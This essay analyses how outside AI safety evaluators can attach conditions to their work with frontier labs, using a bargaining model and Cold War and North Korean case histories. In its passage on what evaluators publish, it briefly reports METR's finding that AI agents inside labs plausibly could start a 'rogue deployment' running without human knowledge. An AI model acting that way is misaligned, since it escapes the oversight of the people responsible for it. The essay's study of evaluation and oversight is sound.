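# Conditional cooperation between AI safety researchers and frontier labs

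## What conditional engagement is and what outsiders can withhold from AI labs

In conditional cooperation between AI safety researchers and frontier labs, people outside a lab help it on stated terms, and reduce or end that help if the lab breaks them. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. The outsiders are non-profit organisations, academics, philanthropic funders and some private firms. They write tests for dangerous abilities, run them on models, vouch for a lab's safety work, steer job candidates to the lab or give it money. They disagree about whether to ask for anything in return and what to ask for.

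The disagreement began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026, after the heads of several labs called for independent evaluators to work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The labs now want something that particular outsiders have. Diplomats have dealt with this kind of situation for much longer than AI researchers have, so their vocabulary is useful here.

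### Terms from foreign policy

*Terms of Engagement* (Haass and O'Sullivan, 2000) describes engagement in American foreign policy as a strategy that relies to a significant degree on rewards to change how another country behaves. Engagement is conditional when the two sides negotiate a series of exchanges, with one extending benefits in return for changes by the other. It is unconditional when one side offers benefits "without the explicit expectation that a reciprocal act will follow". Haass and O'Sullivan add that governments usually aim conditional engagement at another government, which can sign and keep a bargain, and unconditional engagement at its civil society or private sector, in the hope of strengthening people who will favour cooperation later. An outsider could treat a lab the same way, setting terms for the company, which its leadership can commit, while sharing ideas freely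 with individual researchers, who mostly cannot commit it.

Linkage, a more ambitious form of conditional engagement, makes cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct on another. The term is associated with Richard Nixon's policy towards the Soviet Union. In a letter of 4 February 1969, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, Nixon wrote that Soviet leaders could not expect to "reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension in another. He accepted that cultural and scientific exchanges might reasonably continue regardless.

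Whether a condition is a threat depends on what the other side already expected. Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, defines a positive sanction as an actual or promised reward and a negative sanction as an actual or threatened punishment, both measured from the target's expectations when the attempt to influence it begins. His example is an employer who tells workers they will get no bonus tomorrow unless they work hard today. This is a threat the day before the firm traditionally hands out Christmas bonuses, when workers already expect one, but an offer the day after.

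By this definition, a lab used to free testing before each release will take a new condition on that testing as a threat, whatever the evaluator calls it, while a lab that has never had the service will take the same condition as a promise. Baldwin expects the two to have different effects. Threats tend to produce anxiety and resistance, and they make the target less willing to cooperate on other issues now (the spill-over effect) and on any issue later (the scar effect). Promises burden the promiser when they work, because the promiser then has to deliver, whereas a threatener whose threat fails has to carry it out or publicly back down.

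He also observes that rewarding someone now can make it possible to threaten them later. This is an argument for helping labs freely at first, since a lab that has come to rely on the help has more to lose. But the lab will then see any condition as a threat to take that help away, which is the kind of condition it will resent most. It is hard to say how these effects balance, partly because there is little evidence. Half a century after Baldwin complained that political scientists neglected rewards, Peterson (2024), in *Identifying Positive Sanctions*, finds that scholars still pay less attention to rewards than to punishments.

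### Conditions on the work and conditions on conduct

Conditional engagement can set a condition on the work or on the lab's conduct. For example, an evaluator might agree to test a model only if it may publish what it finds, which is a condition on the work, or only if the lab delays release until it has fixed what the evaluator finds, which is a condition on conduct. Only the condition on conduct is linkage, since it uses the evaluation to change something beyond the evaluation. Winning publication rights is weak evidence that outsiders could also win a delay, because the two requests differ in nearly everything that decides whether a request succeeds. This difference is easy to overlook when both are called "leverage over labs", as they often are.

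Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo is a British organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. As a condition of the work, OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the work's conditions and limits, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This would embarrass OpenAI somewhat if the limits turned out to be severe, but it does not oblige OpenAI to train, release or hold back anything.

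Complying with requests about its conduct can hurt a lab far more. A delay may drive customers to a competitor, and a lab's leaders may see a halt to training as the end of the company. Haass and O'Sullivan found that engagement works best for modest goals, meaning those the target does not see as a threat to its survival. They judged that no amount of incentives would be enough when a government believed a weapons programme was essential to its survival.

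They also recommend "germane" incentives, which are closely related to the matter in question, such as economic rewards for economic behaviour. These incentives reach the officials who decide the matter, and the bargain is easier to defend at home. They concede that an outsider who uses only germane incentives gives up some leverage in each dispute, but they accept this because of the record of linkage, which ties incentives to unrelated matters. They argue that linkage works only when one side is willing to risk the whole relationship for a single concern. The United States tried to tie China's trading status to human rights, but the Chinese government correctly judged that Washington would not sacrifice everything else for human rights, and President Clinton retreated. An evaluator that links its testing to a lab's release decisions is in the same position as Washington if it also wants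 the lab's data, its staff's goodwill and a place in the next round of tests.

The two kinds of condition are not always easy to tell apart. A right to publish may change conduct, since a lab that expects a public report may fix a problem first. A condition that evaluators can speak directly to a company's board is formally about the work, but its purpose is to influence decisions. A fair test is that a condition is on the work if it would not require the lab to do anything differently when no evaluation takes place.

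### What outsiders supply

A condition gives outsiders more leverage when they provide something a lab needs and can't easily get elsewhere.

**Evaluations** are now the most valuable thing outsiders can withhold. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Law adds to the demand. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois act, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from 1 January 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators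 adequate access, information and time. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests that insurers could also use evaluations, since they currently have no trusted third party whose assessments they could use to price catastrophic AI risk.

All of this makes it more valuable for a lab to have an evaluator, but not necessarily any particular one. Anthropic lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. A law that requires an audit can bring business to whichever auditor asks for the least. But a lab cannot easily replace an evaluator's track record. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the organisation had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. A newcomer's approval would carry less weight than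 that of an evaluator with access to all four labs' models.

**Test data** means the questions, tasks and grading methods used to measure what a model can do. Labs need good tests to know whether a model has crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and they can also use hard tests to advertise progress. They write many tests themselves and can buy others from commercial suppliers. Outsiders' advantages are rare expertise and independence from the lab being tested. Once a researcher publishes a test openly, however, every lab has it, and the researcher can no longer withhold it.

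**Endorsements** include public praise, signing a lab's policy, and the approval implied when a respected group appears as a lab's partner. They help a lab with governments, customers and recruits. A lab can replace most endorsers, but not a well-known critic who has changed their mind. Endorsements are easy to give or withhold, so a lab has good reason to believe a threat to withhold one.

**Recruits** at the top of the field are scarce, and labs compete for them. No outside organisation controls the supply. Training programmes, professors and career advisers such as 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board, can make a lab more or less attractive, but each candidate decides alone. If one refuses a job on principle, the lab moves on to the next, who may be slightly less able or less concerned about safety. Withholding recruits would give outsiders real leverage only if many people with the same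 rare skill refused together.

**Money** once mattered more than it does now. A philanthropic grant can shape a young organisation, but a company large enough to fall under the Illinois law takes in over half a billion dollars a year and can raise capital from investors who have no interest in safety conditions. Funders have more influence over evaluators, whose budgets are small. Promising to keep funding an evaluator after a quarrel with a lab may strengthen the evaluator's bargaining position more than a grant to the lab could.

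### A simple bargaining model

These factors can be combined in one inequality. Let V be how much more the outsider's cooperation is worth to the lab than the best substitute. Let C be what the lab would lose by doing what the outsider asks. Let q be the probability the lab assigns to the outsider actually withholding cooperation if the lab refuses.

If the lab complies, it keeps the cooperation and pays the cost, for a net gain of V − C. If it refuses, it keeps the cooperation only when the outsider backs down, which is worth (1 − q)V on average. The lab does better by complying when

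V − C > (1 − q)V, which simplifies to **qV > C**.

Suppose the lab would lose 10 if the outsider withdrew (V) and 4 by complying (C), in whatever units it uses to compare money, reputation and time. It then complies only if it puts the chance that refusing leads to withdrawal (q) above 0.4. At 0.3, it would lose 3 on average by refusing, which is less than 4, so it refuses. At 0.5, it would lose 5 on average by refusing, so it complies. The lab therefore has to think withdrawal is fairly likely, but not certain, for the outsider's threat to work.

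If a rival offers the lab an evaluation worth 8 and asks for nothing, the lab loses only the difference between 10 and 8 when the first outsider leaves, so V falls to 2. Even if the lab is sure that the first outsider will leave if it refuses (q = 1), it loses 2 by refusing and 4 by complying, so no threat to leave is enough to make it comply. Haass and O'Sullivan make the same point about states: incentives lose their force when someone else offers the equivalent unconditionally.

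The outsider can regain leverage in two ways. It can ask for less, because with V at 2 a fully credible threat will still win any concession that would lose the lab less than 2. Publication rights may well be in that range and a delayed release almost certainly is not, which is one reason to expect conditions on the work to survive in a crowded market. Or the rival can adopt the same condition. If both would withdraw together, the lab has no substitute, so a refusal puts the full 10 at risk and the threshold for q returns to 0.4. The lab may also be unsure whether the rival would step in. If it puts that chance at r, the cooperation is worth 10 − 8r more than the expected substitute, and a fully credible threat works as long as r is below 0.75, so outsiders need considerable but not complete solidarity.

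The idea behind V comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that party A's power over party B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as B becomes able to get it elsewhere. A weaker party can therefore improve its position by wanting the thing less, finding other sources of it, or forming a coalition that denies the stronger party its alternatives.

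The model leaves out a lot. A lab that gives way once may expect another demand soon after and count that in C. It may also resist simply because it dislikes threats, as Baldwin would predict. No one can observe V, C or q directly, so the numbers can help show the direction of each factor's effect but can't forecast what a given lab will do.

### Why withholding must be bearable

The outsider's own losses affect q. A lab that knows an evaluator could not survive without access will not believe a threat to leave. Haass and O'Sullivan give the example of the European Union's "critical dialogue" with Iran in the 1990s. Europe bought Iranian energy and sold Iran its goods, and Iran was confident that Europe would never cut those ties. Iran therefore felt little urgency to address European complaints, including those over the death sentence on the novelist Salman Rushdie.

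Suppose an evaluator gains 6 from working with a lab, counting income, knowledge and influence, and would gain 2 in reputation for keeping its word by leaving. If it threatens to leave over the lab's release policy and the lab refuses to change it, the evaluator loses a net 4 by leaving. The lab can work this out too, so q is close to zero and the evaluator has no leverage, however much the lab values the work.

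The result is different for a condition on publication, because most of what the evaluator gains from the work depends on being able to publish it. If the lab refuses, the remaining arrangement may be worth only 1 to the evaluator, who gives up 1 and gains 2 by leaving. Leaving would take no special courage, and the lab knows this. So a condition on the work usually has a lower C and a higher q than a condition on conduct. This seems to be the most important practical difference between them.

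A lab also has leverage over outside evaluators, because it decides who gets access, to which model and for how long. Evaluators who want more access in the future therefore have a reason to be agreeable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often receive limited model access, limited information and little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how outsiders commonly used to see the finished model shortly before its public release, and could learn little about risks that arose earlier, during training or internal use.

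The same inequality applies with the roles reversed. If losing access would be a loss of 6 for the evaluator, and softening a finding would be a loss of 2 in self-respect and reputation, it has an incentive to soften once it puts the chance of losing access above one in three, even if nobody at the lab says anything. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with an invented evaluator called Andy, who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no invitation to the next evaluation. The paper criticizes AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. The standard has rules on conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman argues that it cannot remove the hope of future access. He appears to be right, because a rule can forbid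 payments that depend on the findings but cannot stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back.

### Three positions

People who favor **cooperating freely** with labs mostly defend starting before the terms are good, and few defend helping a lab on any terms. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, came close to this position when it argued for paying outsiders to build better tests. Many companies and governments have made "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take a precaution if a model shows a given ability, and Open Philanthropy points out that these depend on accurate evaluations. On that view, a bad test harms the public whichever lab uses it, and withholding a good test to punish a lab harms everyone else too.

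Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues for taking up the labs' recent offers, which it calls "a good first step", but warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

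The strongest argument for working with labs may be that it makes it easier for legislators to require outside testing. Such a requirement is easier to impose when competent testers already exist, and testers become competent only by working with labs. The Illinois act is consistent with this argument, though the evaluators' earlier work may not have caused it.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, makes the case for refusing to cooperate with labs. The adviser argues that evaluators use charitable and public money to test companies' models for free and get almost nothing back. In the adviser's view, their work assumes that a lab may carry on until someone else proves a particular model dangerous, when the lab should have to prove that its research will not kill people. The adviser knows of no external evaluation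 that has stopped a company from releasing a model or even forced it to postpone a release. Evaluators also depend on the labs for access, and insiders have told the adviser that evaluators would lose that access if they criticised a lab in public.

The essay's sharpest charge is that safety work improves the labs' reputations. In the adviser's words, evaluators "de facto help with" the labs' PR. They list the companies as "partners" on their websites, and outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation is under control.

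The essay's complaint that no regulation requires external audits is out of date, because Illinois has now passed a law that does. That law requires labs to commission and summarise an audit, but not to act on its findings. A reader also objected, in a reply to the essay, that evaluators helped to get several existing laws passed, and that the American drug regulator gained the power to demand proof of safety and efficacy only after decades of weaker rules had laid the groundwork.

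The best reply to the charge that evaluators lend labs their good name is to look at what evaluators publish. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that AI agents inside the companies it studied plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. A company is unlikely to seek that kind of publicity. This reply is weaker for confidential testing, where a lab can mention that outsiders examined its model but the outsiders cannot mention what they were not allowed to see. The charge is therefore strongest where evaluators have failed to secure conditions on their work.

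This criticism also partly supports the case for bargaining. If an evaluator's involvement improves a lab's reputation, the lab gains something of value, which is part of V. The ControlAI adviser concludes that evaluators should stop providing this benefit, but one could equally conclude that they should provide it only in exchange for something.

**Cooperate on conditions.** The broadest statement of this view is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The signatories argue that an evaluation from inside a company is credible only if the evaluator:

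- is independent of the company, keeps full editorial control and takes no payment that depends on its findings;
- works alongside other evaluators with different expertise, and can report where they disagree;
- can publish its methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few protected interests such as security and privacy;
- has protection from retaliation, including funding that will continue after an unflattering report;
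- has access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

These are all conditions on the evaluation work itself. The signatories do not ask any company to delay a model or support a law. They argue that an evaluation without these protections could mislead the public, so insisting on them is part of doing the job properly. This answers much of the complaint that evaluators lend labs credibility, and evaluators can easily hold to this position for the reasons described in the model.

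The letter doesn't say that anyone will withhold work from a company that refuses, so a lab has to guess q. It also asks for several evaluators at each company, which helps catch mistakes but gives the lab substitutes. Whether that weakens the evaluators depends on whether they all insist on the same terms. The signatories include the heads of the evaluation groups Transluce and FAR.AI, an engineering head at SecureBio and a member of METR's policy staff. If one of these organisations stopped working with a lab, the lab might turn to another. But these people signed in a personal capacity, so their employers are free to accept weaker terms.

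## American linkage with the Soviet Union and the nuclear bargain with North Korea

In the bargaining model above, one outsider makes one demand and controls what it threatens to withhold. American policy towards the Soviet Union in the 1970s broke both assumptions. The White House and Congress set different conditions on the same trade deal, and the officials who negotiated with Moscow could not deliver the reward themselves. Two decades later, American negotiators split one large bargain with North Korea into a series of smaller exchanges.

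### Linkage without stated terms

Nixon first applied linkage to arms control. When he took office in January 1969, Soviet leaders were pressing for talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Johnson administration had tried to keep such talks separate from conflicts elsewhere. In his letter of 4 February, Nixon wrote that he wanted the timing of the talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Vietnam peace talks in Paris. He also wanted to keep open the option of no talks at all. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said that if governments negotiated about arms in isolation, they might use the talks as a "safety valve" that made political conflicts safer to continue.

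Later in February, however, Nixon told congressional leaders that progress in one field was not "a condition" of progress in the other, and he made a similar point to President de Gaulle in Paris. Malcolm Toon, an American diplomat who specialised in Soviet affairs, thought Soviet officials were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these exchanges.

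The vagueness let Nixon begin arms talks in November 1969 without admitting that he had dropped a demand, even though the Vietnam War was still going on and there was no settlement in the Middle East. But a threat without a clear demand gives the other side nothing definite to comply with, and makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the threat worked. Soviet leaders signed an agreement on Berlin in 1971 and arms limits in 1972, but they also had other reasons to do so, including alarm at the American opening to China.

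Nixon treated trade the same way, as something that would grow when relations improved. In October 1972, five months after his Moscow summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the two governments signed a trade agreement. Each promised the other "most-favoured-nation" status, which despite its name means the ordinary tariffs a country charges most of its trading partners. The United States had withdrawn that status from nearly all communist countries in the early 1950s, and the president needed Congress's permission to restore it.

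### The exit tax and Congress's condition

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging emigrants for the higher education they had received free. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005), a survey for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the fee could reach the equivalent of several tens of thousands of dollars. It fell mainly on Jews who wanted to move to Israel or the United States. In early October, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with legislation that would deny normal tariffs, US government credit and trade agreements to any communist country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged more than a nominal tax for it.

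The Soviet government soon gave way on the tax. On 20 March 1973, four days after Jackson reintroduced his proposal, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met in closed session to discuss emigration. The Forward reports that the leaders were deciding whether to repeal the tax or only apply it selectively, and that Brezhnev worried about its effect on trade. Pregelj dates the end of the charges to late 1972, while Kissinger later wrote that the tax was suspended in 1973. The Politburo meeting suggests that the tax's future was still undecided that spring, even if officials had already stopped collecting it.

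This is the clearest success for linkage in the Soviet case. The tax was new and specific, so Soviet leaders could drop it without changing their emigration system, and they still expected a valuable trade deal. But the pressure may only have tipped the balance, since Brezhnev had never fully supported the tax.

Jackson kept the legislation alive, now to secure freer emigration in general. Brezhnev lobbied against it in person, telling congressional leaders in June 1973 that 95 per cent of Soviet Jews were free to leave and that his government had approved 60,200 applications in 1972. Eliot, in *Brezhnev's Figures on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, checked these numbers for the State Department and found that only about 31,500 people had left that year. He concluded that the 95 per cent almost certainly ignored applications that officials had refused even to accept. Some of Brezhnev's errors may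 have been innocent, but he evidently cared what the legislators thought.

The amendment was a threat by Baldwin's definition, because Soviet leaders already had a signed promise of normal tariffs and Congress added a condition to it.

### From private assurances to a public number

By 1974 Kissinger was secretary of state and was negotiating with both Jackson and the Soviet government. He hoped to satisfy Jackson with private Soviet descriptions of how emigration would work. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*, a White House press file, contains the letters the two men exchanged on 18 October 1974. Kissinger wrote that he had assurances that Soviet authorities would not punish people for applying to leave, would handle applications in order and without discrimination, and would keep the exit tax suspended.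 He stated an "assumption" that emigration would rise from its 1973 level to match applications, but he gave no number.

Jackson supplied the number in his reply, which set 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance". That was over 70 per cent more than the number of people who had left in 1973, the highest year so far. He released both letters to the press the same day. Within days the White House had to explain that Soviet officials had promised principles but no figures, and that the president had agreed only to take Jackson's number into account.

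Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, handed Kissinger a letter on 26 October denying that his government had given any assurances and adding that fewer people now wanted to leave. Kissinger did not mention the letter when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee in early December. He told senators that they had to take the understanding on "faith", because Soviet officials would repudiate it if he called it an agreement. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reports that the Soviet news agency Tass published the letter on 18 December, five days after the Senate had passed the bill. Congress went ahead anyway, and President Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975.

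The act let the president waive the emigration test, but it ruled out a private understanding by requiring him to report to Congress that he had received assurances about future Soviet emigration practices. The first waiver would last 18 months, and he would then have to renew it. The Soviet government answered that it would repudiate any statement that it had given assurances, would not accept a trade status subject to political conditions, and would not bring the 1972 agreement into force. American officials announced the rejection on 14 January.

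A separate law that same winter limited new Export-Import Bank credit for the Soviet Union to $300 million unless Congress approved more. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry, puts Soviet hopes for American credit as high as $40 billion. Even if that figure is much too high, the limit left Soviet leaders little to gain by complying. JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* reports that Jackson said after the rejection that Moscow had wanted subsidised capital more than ordinary trade. If he was right, the credit limit may have contributed as much as his own amendment to the agreement's collapse.

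In the model's terms, V fell while C rose. Western European governments were willing to lend to Moscow without conditions on emigration, which lowered V further. C rose because, by complying, the Soviet government would now also have appeared to the world to be taking orders from an American senator about its own citizens. An AI evaluator that has a private understanding with a lab could face the same problem if a friendly campaign group announced the understanding as a public target.

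Kissinger tried to restore the quiet arrangement in February 1975. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he asked Gromyko for an informal, unrecorded understanding that emigration would return to about 35,000 a year, and said he wanted Congress to remove the emigration conditions and the ceiling on credit. Gromyko refused to give a "figure in any form about the future". He could easily refuse by then because Kissinger had just shown that he could not speak for Congress.

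### What the emigration figures show

*A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts 2019) gives yearly numbers of Jews and their relatives who left on Israeli visas. Many changed destination on the way and settled elsewhere, mostly in the United States, so the totals here include both those who went to Israel and those who didn't. All figures are in thousands.

| Year | To Israel | Elsewhere | Total |
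|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | no figure | 1.0 |
| 1971 | 13.0 | 0.05 | 13.1 |
| 1972 | 31.4 | 0.25 | 31.7 |
| 1973 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 34.8 |
| 1974 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 20.6 |
| 1975 | 8.3 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| 1976 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| 1977 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.8 |
| 1978 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| 1979 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 |
| 1980 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 21.5 |

Gromyko's explanation that fewer people wanted to leave can account for only part of the fall in emigration. JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* cites a research bureau's count that, between 1968 and 1979, 598,100 Jews were sent the invitations from Israel that applicants needed. Only 228,700 received exit visas and reached Vienna. Some who held invitations never meant to use them, but the surplus was so big that Soviet officials could largely decide how many people left each year.

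It is unclear whether the public demand backfired. Emigration fell by more than 60 per cent between 1973 and 1975, but roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the amendment was law. According to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, visas dropped from 4,300 in October 1973 to 1,600 in February 1974 and stayed between 1,500 and 2,000 a month for the rest of that year. After the rejection, they averaged about 1,100 a month in 1975. Soviet leaders could have been reacting early to the House of Representatives, which passed its version in December 1973. But Israel and its Arab neighbours had also just fought a war, which gave some Jews a reason to stay and gave Moscow, the Arabs' ally, a reason to send Israel fewer people.

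Soviet Germans and Armenians in the same records provide a rough comparison. Emigration of Soviet Germans reached a high of 6,345 in 1974 and fell only 9 per cent in 1975. Armenian emigration rose from 1,500 to 2,400. The Soviet government was therefore not closing its borders to everyone, and Congress had made a public cause of Jewish emigration, not of the other two. This supports the view that linkage backfired, although the war would also have affected only Jewish emigration.

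Supporters of the amendment say it maintained pressure on the Soviet Union and, according to JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, credit it with the release of many tens of thousands of people. The record emigration in 1979 fits their view better than it fits the view that the amendment backfired, because the amendment was still in force. The low emigration from 1975 to 1977 fits their view less well. In *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate*, written in 1976, Shindler noted that more than 30,000 people a year left while the two governments were actively bargaining, and that emigration stayed at about 14,000 once the bargaining lapsed. On his account, the useful pressure came from active negotiation, and a law that remained in force after negotiations failed exerted much less.

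A third reading is that emigration followed the general state of relations. It rose with détente in the early 1970s and collapsed in 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States imposed sanctions. But it more than tripled between 1976 and 1979, when relations were getting worse.

The figures make most sense if Soviet leaders let people emigrate when they hoped for something specific in return. In 1972 and 1973 they hoped for the trade agreement. In 1978 and 1979 they wanted trade benefits again, as well as Senate ratification of a new arms treaty. In 1975 they had just lost the trade agreement and had little prospect of another. A paper in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library similarly concludes that concern for relations with the United States was central to Soviet emigration decisions from 1970 to 1980, but cautions that no one could be certain without the Soviet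 archives. Eleven yearly totals can't settle the matter, and historians still disagree about the amendment.

If this is right, Jackson's legislation worked best before it passed. While it was pending, Soviet leaders could hope to prevent it by making concessions, and they dropped the exit tax. Once it had passed, concessions gained them nothing until they accepted terms they had publicly called unacceptable. They did not get normal tariffs even in 1979, when 51,000 people left.

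The condition also outlived its purpose. Mass emigration began under Mikhail Gorbachev, and 185,000 people left for Israel alone in 1990. Pregelj found that in 2005 Russia was still subject to the amendment and depended on a finding, renewed twice a year, that it did not restrict emigration. Congress did not end this arrangement until 2012. A target has less reason to comply with a condition if it expects to remain under review afterward.

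### The Agreed Framework step by step

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, the material for one kind of nuclear bomb, and a plant for extracting it from used fuel. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022) describes the crisis that followed, which lasted 18 months. It ended on 21 October 1994, when Robert Gallucci for the United States and Kang Sok Ju for North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. The two sides arranged their obligations in order:

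1. North Korea would freeze the reactor and the extraction plant within a month and stop building two larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, would stay on site to monitor the freeze.
2. The United States would supply heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy, and would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, whose fuel is harder to turn into bombs. The target date was 2003.
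3. The two governments would lower trade barriers and open liaison offices in each other's capitals.
4. Once builders had finished a significant part of the light-water project, but before any key nuclear components arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA account for all the nuclear material it had ever made.
5. North Korea would then dismantle its old reactors, finishing by the time the new ones were complete.

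The new reactors would together produce about 2,000 megawatts. For the first year, 1995, the Congressional Research Service (2002) gives 50,000 tons of oil, while NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, gives 150,000 tons by October. Both give 500,000 tons a year after that, until the first new reactor was ready.

The order of these steps limited what each side could lose. North Korea stopped producing plutonium first, but until the reactors were well advanced, it could keep its facilities and withhold information about its past production. The United States supplied oil month by month and held back the components needed to make the reactors work until the IAEA had resolved its questions about that production. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* likewise places full inspection before dismantlement, and notes that the Clinton administration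 needed Congress to carry out its part.

### What each side delivered

North Korea kept the plutonium freeze for eight years, and inspectors were present throughout. It also let American technicians seal about 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters under IAEA monitoring. But it obstructed the agency's efforts to preserve evidence of how much plutonium it had already extracted. The full accounting never took place, although the agreed sequence of steps did not yet require it.

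The Americans were late in meeting nearly all their commitments. Two weeks after the signing, the Republicans won both houses of Congress, and many of them disliked the deal. Money for the oil came slowly, and shipments were often late. The reactor consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), relied on South Korea and Japan for most of its reactor money and did not break ground until August 1997. It poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002, a few months before the target year. The liaison offices never opened, and the United States made only small cuts to its trade sanctions in 1995 and did not ease them substantially until 2000.

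North Korea, meanwhile, had started looking for another way to make a bomb. In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly went to Pyongyang and accused the North Koreans of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other main bomb material. American officials said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied having admitted it. *Agreed Framework*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department until 2000, as saying that American officials knew of the cheating "starting in 1998".

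KEDO suspended oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea removed the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Whether the bargain was worth making

Defenders of the Agreed Framework can point to the plutonium North Korea did not make. The deal stopped construction of the two larger reactors, which, once finished, could have produced enough for dozens of bombs within a few years. Neither ever came into operation. The American side had not delivered a working reactor by the time the deal ended, so it lost mostly oil and some expensive building work, a low price for eight years without new plutonium. Events after 2002 strengthen this defence, because North Korea began making weapons material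 at Yongbyon almost as soon as the freeze ended.

The best criticism of the deal is that the United States paid for a pause and left the means of production in place. North Korea kept the reactor, the extraction plant and the fuel rods, so it could resume within weeks. Inspectors watched the declared sites but had no general right to search elsewhere, so North Korea could have hidden a uranium programme. The hardest demand, a full account of past production, came so late in the sequence that North Korea never had to meet it. A critic could reasonably say that North Korea was paid to pause its visible route to a bomb while it explored a hidden one. The enrichment plant it showed to American visitors in 2010 makes the original accusation harder to dismiss, whatever the programme amounted to in 2002.

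The defence of the deal seems stronger on plutonium, and the criticism stronger on the deal as a whole. Neither settles how the United States should have responded to the uranium programme. North Korea had broken its wider commitments, and ignoring that would have made future conditions worthless. But stopping the oil put at risk the plutonium freeze, the one commitment North Korea was still keeping, and the United States had no good way to maintain it without the oil.

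### One large demand and a series of exchanges

Public conditions can work, since the main text of the Agreed Framework was public and North Korea kept its freeze for eight years. The Soviet and North Korean cases differed in what each government had to accept. North Korea signed obligations that it had negotiated, and could present them at home as a trade in which a superpower also took on duties. The Soviet government learned from an American senator's press release that it was supposed to issue 60,000 visas.

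The size of each exchange also mattered. Jackson asked for a permanent change in how the Soviet state controlled its population, and the only way to punish refusal was to give up the whole trade agreement. Each step in the Korean deal was smaller, and inspectors could check the freeze directly. Withholding the next shipment of oil was a believable threat because the United States would lose almost nothing by carrying it out. In the model, dividing the bargain lowered C at each step and raised q. It also gave each side evidence of the other's reliability before it risked more, though after years of late deliveries that evidence was mostly discouraging.

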